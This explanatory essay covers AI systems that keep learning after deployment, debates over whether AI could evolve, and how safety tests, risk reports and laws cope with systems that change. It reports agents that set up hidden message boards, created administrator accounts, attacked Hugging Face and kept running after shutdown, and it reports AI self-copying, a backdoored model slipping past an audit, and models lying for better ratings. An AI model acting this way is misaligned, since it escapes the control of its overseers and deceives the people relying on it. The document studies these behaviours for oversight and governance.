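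On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It later removed the store from that research environment. By 25 July, OpenAI believed it had stopped all use and training of the main model and of models derived from it, but four days later it found another version from the same family still running.

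The habit of looking for other agents may also persist in models that OpenAI did not shut down. OpenAI says it found improvised channels in the training of "some OpenAI models", including the one responsible for most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also used the board, had already been released to the public.

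## The dispute over evolvable AI and who controls copying

OpenAI started all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI chose which techniques spread on the agents' message board. Three months earlier, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) warned that AI systems might begin to evolve in the biological sense, and the danger would depend on who controls the copying.

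The paper was written by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The three researchers think such systems could become dangerous long before AI matches human intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but changes mammals' behavior in ways that help it spread.

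### Four conditions

Evolution needs copying, variation among the copies, heredity (copies resemble their source) and selection, but it doesn't need genes or cells. An AI model can succeed in the evolutionary sense because people reuse, adapt or combine the versions that perform best, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

| Condition | How AI systems meet it | What still limits it |
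|---|---|---|
| Copying | Companies and users copy weights, prompts and agents | Agents rarely copy themselves |
| Variation | Developers retrain and merge models, and some agents rewrite their own code | Most self-rewriting happens in closed test environments |
| Heredity | Weights, add-on modules and memory files carry changes forward | Most instances lose what they learned when a session ends |
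| Selection | Tests, users and markets favour some versions | People choose most of the criteria |

Copying is the condition that current AI systems meet least well. In April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accepted that no known agent could fully replicate itself and that people still maintain the machines AI runs on. In July, their answer to a critic, *Reply to Boudry* (2026), stated that AI systems had already replicated without explicit prompting and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting flaws in other computers. Both statements can be true, because an agent that can copy its files to another machine may still be unable to keep that machine running or avoid removal. The reply adds that these abilities did not come from evolution but could allow it to start.

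### Breeders and ecosystems

In the PNAS paper's breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as they do with crops and livestock. Promptbreeder, for example, improves the instructions given to language models through repeated variation and selection. AutoML-Zero rediscovered central ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs from basic mathematical operations.

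In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the selection criteria. Variants become common because they are good at spreading, taking resources or evading limits. Müller and his co-authors expect selfish behaviour to be the normal result.

Much of their evidence comes from experiments with digital organisms. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a world of small programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, a survey of living and artificial systems, describes what evolved there, none of which Ray had set as a goal. Shorter programs spread because they copied themselves faster. Then parasites appeared that needed other programs to reproduce. Hosts developed resistance, and hyper-parasites exploited the parasites. Some programs began to cooperate, and cheats invaded their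 groups.

Avida, a platform from 1993, has features of both scenarios because researchers control part of the selection but the programs copy themselves. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes how researchers choose tasks, such as adding two numbers, and give programs that complete them extra processor time, which lets those programs copy themselves faster. Parasites also evolved in Avida, and their conflict with hosts repeatedly produced more complex programs.

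These experiments show that cheating and parasitism require no intelligence or malice. They are weaker evidence about how close AI is to an ecosystem, because Ray's programs could copy themselves from the start.

### Why AI might evolve faster than organisms

Müller and his co-authors expect AI to evolve faster than organisms, partly because it has the two advantages in Lo and Zhao's model, inherited learning and deliberate search. They also expect AI systems to borrow from other lineages, which that model leaves out. Bacteria can do this by acquiring resistance genes from very different bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes an AI equivalent, in which a language model predicts what it would need to replicate and survive, then finds code that provides it. A useful ability could then spread between systems with no common ancestor, and a developer who watched only one model's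 descendants would miss it.

### The proposal to control reproduction

Müller and his co-authors want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says this control must be "absolute and complete". People would have to approve any step an agent takes to deploy or host itself. Developers would also have to track and review the add-on modules and merged models through which systems inherit changes, and routinely test for deception.

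They ask for complete control because partial control could favor the AI agents that evade it, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter deletes 99% of an ordinary agent's copies but only half the copies of an agent that hides. The hiding agent's copies then survive at 50 times the rate, so its share of the population could grow from one in a million to a majority in four rounds.

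However, a filter doesn't have to be perfect. If each hidden agent makes fewer than two copies per round, deleting half of them is enough to make that variant die out too. Control fails only if some variant more than replaces itself despite the filter. "Absolute" control is therefore a safety margin more than a strict requirement, and the margin is reasonable if nobody knows how well the best-hidden variant will evade the filter. Absolute control is also impossible for open-weight models, which people have already copied to their own machines.

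### Hendrycks's argument and the case for domestication

The PNAS paper also addresses an older dispute. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between AI companies already works as Darwinian selection. In his account, companies that hold back fall behind their rivals, so the systems that spread are the ones that help their owners win, even if those systems deceive people or gain power. He concluded that selection would come to favour AIs over humans.

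In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks that selection doesn't make every creature selfish, and that the outcome depends on what breeders or the environment reward. Dog breeders stop aggressive dogs from reproducing, so dogs have become friendly. AI companies, customers and regulators likewise prefer helpful, obedient systems. Boudry and Friederich therefore regard present AI as domesticated, though they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

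Their test is who controls reproduction, and it allows for partial cases. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them roam unsupervised and choose their own mates.

Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with animal breeding makes AI seem safer than it is. Breeding a cow for more milk doesn't make it better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could weaken the advantage that lets people stay in control. Anyone can also copy and alter an open-weight model. Even if its developer selected for obedience, a social media platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal may select for skill at attacks.

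Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. He also argues that selection by many people with different aims is still breeding. Medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, and their varied preferences made it less likely that all crops would develop in the same direction. If a criminal breeds a harmful AI, the harm comes from the criminal's purposes. Boudry applies the same reasoning to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code but reproduce mainly according to their scores on tests that people chose.

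Boudry is right that selection by many people differs from a process in which no one chooses, but people's choices can still produce traits that nobody intended. ChatGPT's users helped select for flattery by approving of it, even though OpenAI's written standards discouraged it. Flattery is very different from a drive for self-preservation, so this example is stronger evidence against the idea that breeding is safe than against Boudry's narrower claim about selfishness.

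The chess comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so playing better doesn't help it get around its operators. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a closer comparison. Their skill at exploiting security flaws made them harder to contain, as Müller and his co-authors would expect. But they seem to have been trying to pass a test, and the investigators found no drive for dominance. Capability can therefore weaken human control even if Boudry is right about what AI systems pursue.

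### The exchange in July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which argued that the original paper overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller and colleagues replied that breeding itself can go wrong. As systems become more complex, they argued, people will have to judge them by their behaviour without understanding how they work, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

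Boudry accepted this in *What Does AI Want?*, but pointed out that people bred dogs for millennia without understanding genetics. That precedent is less reassuring for AI, because a breeder who overlooks a rare fault has a few dangerous dogs, while a company that overlooks one may copy it into every instance used by hundreds of millions of people.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues worry that a deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to replicate. Boudry answers that deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive, but its genes spread because the eyes fool predators. In his view, a language model only imitates deceptive people, and fooling someone has no effect on whether it will be copied.

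This argument works well for a model with frozen weights and no memory, but poorly for one that learns from its users' approval. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, lies about failed bookings became more common because they earned better ratings, much as the moth's markings spread because they worked. The lies could spread this way even if the model had no interest of its own in the result.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. They want policy to address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution often ignores the harm of going without a technology. He gives the example of opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels and so caused many deaths from air pollution. But he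 too supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so this argument matters more for measures with greater downsides, such as restricting open-weight models.

### How close AI is to blind evolution

All of them agree that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous. They differ mainly over how soon it could begin and how many generations it would need. Boudry thinks AI would develop a drive for survival or dominance only if someone programmed it in or if blind selection ran for a long time, which he puts at thousands of generations in one essay and millions in another. In a loop that produces one generation an hour, 10,000 generations would take 14 months and a million would take 114 years.

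Müller and his co-authors have reason to expect fewer generations, because inherited learning and deliberate design can replace many rounds of trial and error. But those advantages help most when there is a known goal, which blind selection lacks. Nobody has measured how many generations a language-model agent would need to develop a lasting drive to preserve itself, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

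They also disagree about what would happen next. Boudry expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and security software, in which neither side wins for good, with obedient AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The PNAS paper gives a grimmer precedent, the cyanobacteria that filled the atmosphere with oxygen. These microbes made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier life without competing with most of it directly.

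### Learning inside a company's product

A company that runs a learning AI on its own servers controls the copying of the model, because it starts the instances and can shut them down, but it may not control how what the instances learn is copied. Similarly, resistant bacteria can evolve inside a hospital even though the hospital controls its building.

| Case | What decides which variants spread | What makes the copies | Closest scenario |
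|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Mainly researchers' coding tests | A program with fixed rules | Breeding |
| Cursor's Composer | Rewards based on programmers' reactions, then Cursor's tests | Cursor | Breeding |
| A shared memory with no review | Success at users' tasks | Agents that write and read notes | In between |
| OpenAI's message board | Usefulness to the agents | The agents | Ecosystem of techniques |

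Learning inside a product counts as breeding if the developer sets the criterion for selection and can refuse a variant before it spreads. It becomes more like an ecosystem as agents take over the copying and which variants last depends on the agents' circumstances. Most shared memories would fall in between, because the developer chooses the tasks but doesn't choose which notes are kept. The developer can end the process by switching everything off, but that doesn't let it control which variants spread while the process is running.

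According to a summary of Boudry's talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", in which being Darwinian is a matter of degree. His own framework therefore allows for a company keeping its model domesticated while techniques evolve freely among the instances.

### How a developer could tell that it had lost control

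Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to ask whether a system can "become a lineage" by checking whether it can create new instances, keep inherited changes, vary them, face selection and act on the outside world. They would also require developers to keep records of how prompts, memories, tools and models descend from one another. Regulators could use these records to determine who controls selection, which they couldn't do from the five checks alone because a system could have all five properties and still be under its developer's control.

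The clearest evidence that a developer has lost control of selection would be a variant that keeps spreading after the developer has found it and selected against it. Suppose that 1% of instances load a harmful note and the odds of loading it double every day. The developer then lowers the score of every task that uses the note. If the developer still controls selection, the odds should start to fall. After a week, about one instance in 13,000 will load the note if the odds halve each day, but 56% will if they keep doubling. In the second case, something other than the developer's score is determining what spreads.

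If one penalty fails, the developer may only have designed it badly. When Composer exploited its reward, Cursor changed the reward and reports that this fixed the problem, which suggests that Cursor still controlled selection. If a developer's repeated corrections all failed, that would be much stronger evidence that it had lost control of selection.

An earlier warning could come from two notes that are equally useful for the developer's tasks. If the one that is harder to find and delete becomes more common, selection has started to favor evading deletion as well as usefulness. Without records of descent, the developer might see only that average task scores were still good.

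A behaviour that returns after deletion is harder to interpret. When OpenAI's agents set up new message boards after losing their old notes, the model's weights had probably produced the same behaviour again, so the fix was to retrain the model. If records showed that the new notes descended from surviving copies of the old ones, the developer would have to find those copies too.

For whole agents, the sign would be copies that run on computers the developer did not assign to them and that make further copies after the developer has shut down the ones on its own servers. The developer would then have lost control of reproduction as well as selection, and restoring an earlier version on its own servers would not remove the copies running elsewhere.

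## Safety tests, risk reports and laws when a system keeps changing

Even a developer with full control over copying needs to know what it is copying. Safety testers, companies and lawmakers have mostly relied on somebody examining a version that people then use unchanged. If a system learns while people use it, it gradually becomes different from the version that was examined.

### How a test result goes out of date

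The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a system's abilities can change after a test. CodeBot, its imaginary coding assistant, might get better at attacking software by talking to many security researchers who discuss software flaws for good reasons. An earlier test that found it weak at this would then no longer be accurate.

Developers usually add safety training late, when it can correct what earlier training got wrong. If the weights are then frozen, no later training can undo the correction. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a "last-mover advantage". A system that learns in use keeps training on its users' work after its safety training, which could undo the correction.

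Developers also lose some of the benefit of removing dangerous material from the pre-training data. A frozen model that finds this material online can use only what it can take in during one session, while a learning system could absorb it over months. A company that offers customers extra training for a model can scan a customer's whole data set before training, but a malicious user could feed a learning system one example at a time, which is much harder to spot.

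Testers can't easily reproduce months of accumulated memory either, and this can lead them to miss harmful behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put bugs into code only once it had worked through several contexts with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit had caught the bad models in all its earlier exercises of this kind, but it missed this one. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. This was a single model designed to get past an audit, but the trigger was quite ordinary. Anthropic says its own staff don't currently use models in a way that would set off the behaviour, though a new tool could change that.

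Developers could retest after every update, but the number of updates may be enormous. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company updating its own model every minute, which makes 720,000 updates a day. Nobody can run expert red-teaming that often. Chan says the reinforcement learning that gives models much of their good behaviour is also too large and expensive to repeat each time.

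Even an automatic test that is easy to run will raise false alarms. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and the developer wants to notice a fall to 98%. A test of about 800 requests would detect the fall four times out of five, if the developer accepts a false alarm in one test out of 20. But running that test every hour would produce more than one false alarm a day. Cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 tests, or about one every six weeks, would take roughly 1,800 requests per test. Neither test is likely to find a behaviour that appears once in a million sessions.

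Chan suggests some checks that might remain practical as a system changes. Small classifiers can read a model's internal activity while it works, and she reports that they perform about as well as language-model classifiers with a fraction of the compute. Metamorphic tests check that a system's behavior stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way day and night, and a tester can check this even after the laws change. She cautions that researchers haven't yet applied these methods to systems that keep learning, and that the methods probably won't be enough.

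The Initiative hopes that researchers will eventually check the mechanism behind a behaviour. If they knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse, they could check those features after every batch of updates and might see them weaken before the model's answers changed. Current methods describe a model at one moment, and nobody has a mature way to follow a mechanism through a million updates.

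### What companies' risk reports cover

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic discussed how a bad goal might spread between instances. Suppose an instance working in Claude Code comes across something that gives it such a goal. To pass the goal on, the instance would have to edit shared code, send an internal message or ask a user to post something. Automatic monitors or employees read all of these text channels. Anthropic concludes that if a large piece of such text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. A first attempt might also spread too little to do harm but still be noticed.

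Anthropic claims this protection only against attacks that take days or do damage that people can undo. It accepts that a model might write in code or find a channel that nobody monitors, but considers the risk low for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's experience three months later suggests that a few days may be too long. The attack on Hugging Face took over the agents' message board in less than 12 hours. Finding the text isn't enough either, since staff who had seen an earlier board hadn't grasped its importance. Those agents were also taking a test, and Anthropic's main monitoring system doesn't cover most tests, though the company logs most tests and can investigate afterwards. Anthropic might well have noticed such a board sooner than OpenAI did, but even where its main system applies, researchers read only about 50 flagged sessions a week.

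In his 2026 post for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen called Anthropic's treatment reasonable and found nothing comparable from other companies. Google DeepMind's document on Gemini 3.1 and xAI's on Grok 4.1 had no substantial analysis of losing control of the model. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5 also lacked one, but it gave more of the relevant evidence, such as evidence about monitoring. Meta's report on Muse Spark reached an overall judgement about loss of control but did not cover spread.

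Mallen complains that the section on spread in Anthropic's report seems to have had no effect on the rest of the report. The overall assessment doesn't mention that section, and assumes that the model's motives at the start of use will last. He wants Anthropic to treat spread as a separate route to disaster and to discuss whether the model's motives are stable.

He also expects Anthropic's main reassurance to stop holding as models improve. That reassurance is that Mythos Preview isn't currently good enough at long-term planning and concealment to spread a goal unnoticed. Anthropic could then argue that earlier models never tried, but Mallen thinks this would be weak evidence about a more capable model, because he expects greater capability to make such spread possible.

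According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The report's main threat models are misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and spread between instances still isn't among them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the report's topics, a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Such a case is a problem for the April argument, which depends on somebody reading what the agents write.

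The reporting schedule is another difficulty. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic expects to issue a risk report every three to six months and a system card with each new model. A loop that runs every hour completes about 2,200 rounds in three months. A useful report on such a system would have to describe how it learns and what limits the learning, because any description of its current behaviour would soon be out of date.

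### Rules for systems that learn after sale

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules for "high-risk" systems that keep learning after sale. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the act's requirements. For most kinds of high-risk system outside regulated products, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

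Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider fixed in advance don't count, as long as the technical documentation describes them in detail and explains how the system will stay compliant. So the first assessment can cover a range of changes that the system may later make by learning.

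In an inner loop, though, nobody decides to make an unplanned change, so the provider has to discover that one has happened. The act relies on monitoring after sale for this. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems, but the article doesn't specify how often. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, in which time an hourly loop completes 360 rounds. The deadline is shorter in the gravest cases.

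Article 15 directly addresses only one kind of feedback loop. Providers must remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its future inputs. This requirement fits a hiring tool that learns from decisions it helped to make, but it is a poor fit for a coding agent whose notes lead other agents to skip safety tests, since that fault isn't bias in the usual sense.

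None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of the same idea for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit power to approve "predetermined change control plans". Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a company describes the changes it plans to make, how it will retrain and test the software, what results an update must achieve, and what the benefits and risks are. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The plan can include updates that install automatically and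 updates that differ from one hospital to another.

An FDA plan splits the release check between the regulator, which makes its decision once, in advance, and the company, which repeats the tests for each update. This works for a program that looks for tumours in scans, because doctors can agree on most of the right answers and on how many misses are too many. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose agent.

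*EnzymeRSI* (2026) applies a similar discipline to a research system that revises its own prompts and workflow for designing enzymes. Hou, Yang and colleagues fix the rules before each comparison, and the system then adopts a change everywhere, keeps it for limited use or rolls it back. On one task, the system adopted only two changes in 39 rounds. It also had the clear target of ranking protein variants accurately.

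The high-risk rules and the FDA plans don't apply to general-purpose models themselves. A company that turns one into a hiring tool or a medical device has to follow them for that product, but they don't normally cover an ordinary chatbot or coding agent. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, providers normally update their report on a leading model at least every six months. The rules for general-purpose models have no equivalent of Article 43's rule on changes fixed in advance.

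The act identifies the most capable models mainly by the computing power used to train them. A technology lawyer argues in Mint that this will stop working, because a small model could stay below any threshold and still become very capable in one field through use. He would make developers responsible for guardrails that survive further learning, and make the businesses that deploy the model strictly liable for whatever happens after that. He compares the developer to an electricity company, whose responsibility ends at the household meter. The comparison fails if the developer pools what the model learns from all its customers. Harmful behavior the model learned from one customer could spread to another customer's system, and the second customer could do little to prevent it.

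### Learning during use as a safeguard

A system that learns quickly can also learn corrections quickly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) bases part of its argument on this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The paper's safety case is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

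The developer trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judge, or a model that imitates one, decides who won. If the rules are good enough, honesty is the best strategy, and training makes the agent's error rate low. New kinds of work could raise it again, so the developer continues to put every action to debate during use and retrains the agent after every k actions.

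Let ρ be the most harm that a single decision can do, and T the number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than a constant times

ρk√T.

Retraining ten times as often divides this limit by ten, so a shorter cycle makes the system safer in this case. The limit on the total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions only double it, and the limit on the average loss per decision halves.

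The rest of the design limits the possible harm. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time. The developer then resets the datacentre so that small acts of sabotage can't build up from one run to the next. A second version of the model debates the agent's finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

Buhl and colleagues accept that the argument fails where a few errors can do great harm. In an example with invented numbers, an agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% makes about ten errors. Ten errors may be tolerable if sabotage requires 100 bad actions, but not if it requires only one.

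They also say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. Nobody knows how to make sure that a model isn't holding back certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Training during use may also make the agent more capable, which could enable it to take more harmful actions.

The formula also assumes that the training signal is right. If the signal is wrong, more frequent retraining only teaches the system the wrong behaviour sooner. Frequent retraining did not stop Composer from learning to avoid risky edits.

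*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes a more modest use of the same idea: daily character training. Safety training would then come last again, though only once a day. Jackson and colleagues have shown with Composer that a company can retrain and release a model that often. But they train it on users' reactions, so their results don't show that daily character training would work.

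The benefit of these sessions depends on how much of the damage each one repairs. Suppose learning in use lowers the refusal rate by one percentage point a day, and each daily session reverses a quarter of the accumulated loss. The loss then levels off at about four points. Without the sessions, it would reach 30 points in a month. If each session reverses only a twentieth, the loss levels off at about 20 points.

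Retraining a model that misbehaves might also be a more robust fix than adding a line to its system prompt, which companies often do. But a system that is good at learning skills while in use may not be as good at learning to behave well.

Developers could instead try to protect safety training from later learning. The Initiative suggests separating the stable parts of a system from the parts that learn. Chan draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured beliefs as a web in which experience constantly revises the beliefs at the edge but rarely changes those at the centre, such as the rules of logic. She wants AI systems to keep their basic values near the centre, but notes that skills in a neural network rest on a broad foundation and are hard to isolate.

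### Delays that practical measures add and remove

A safeguard can slow the loop or speed up the response to a bad variant. The table applies the simple growth rule to the same invented variant as before, which starts in 1 of every 10,000 instances and is copied 1.5 times as often as its rivals.

| Arrangement | Rounds before the spread stops | Share of instances reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly updates, three days to respond | 72 | Nearly all |
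| Hourly updates, rollback cuts the response to two days | 48 | Nearly all |
| Hourly updates, 100 separate memories, three days to respond | 72 | At most 1% |
| Hourly updates, automatic limit on drift | 12 | 1.3% |
| Daily versions, three days to respond | 3 | 0.03% |

Daily versions do best here. The developer releases what the system has learned once a day, which delays a useful lesson by half a day on average but gives testers a fixed version to examine. However, if the developer builds each day's learning into one shared set of weights, a bad change reaches every instance at once, so the benefit depends on whether the test catches it. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), a developer who retrains a whole model should compare its behaviour with a frozen baseline before redeploying it. In practice, developers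 of large systems almost always update only part of the model, so that it forgets less.

A limit on drift stops the learning automatically, without waiting for a person to notice a problem. In the table, an hourly test stops it once refusals have fallen by about one percentage point, which happens when the variant has reached about 1% of instances (assuming those instances never refuse). The limit delays useful learning only when it is triggered, which may be a false alarm. The Initiative would like regulators to require such limits, with automatic retesting, but acknowledges that nobody has fully developed them.

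Separate memories confine the variant as long as it starts in only one memory and nothing else connects them. OpenAI had meant to keep its test agents apart, but they came into contact through a software store. Separation also keeps useful lessons from spreading, unless somebody reviews them and copies them to the other memories. But it lets overseers compare groups of agents. If the agents that share one memory start to behave differently from the rest, the cause is probably in that memory.

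Readable memory adds no delay by itself, and it makes problems faster to trace and repair. Reading every note before other instances can use it would add delay. If 10,000 instances each write one note a minute, they produce 14.4 million a day. A person who spends ten seconds on each can read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take 5,000 people. Automatic filters would have to do most of the reading. If the memory is text, the filters can at least check what an agent has kept as well as what it was shown.

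A problem that begins between two monthly tests goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average, which is far too long for a loop that repeats every hour. Monthly tests are better at catching gradual decline, which a comparison with the previous day's version can miss. Testers should give the system copies of real memories and test it over several sessions, since the model that got past Anthropic's audit behaved well until it had used its memory file several times.

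Rollback shortens the repair but not the time before the repair starts, so it makes almost no difference to the spread in the table. It does limit how long people are left with the bad version. OpenAI needed about a day to restore an earlier GPT-4o. To have a good version to restore, a developer must keep old ones for longer than a problem might go unnoticed. OpenAI took about nine days to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a developer that might be equally slow would need copies more than nine days old. It would also have to restore the memory along with the weights, or the old model would read the same bad notes. A log of what the system learned and when, which the Initiative also proposes, would help the developer decide how far back to go.
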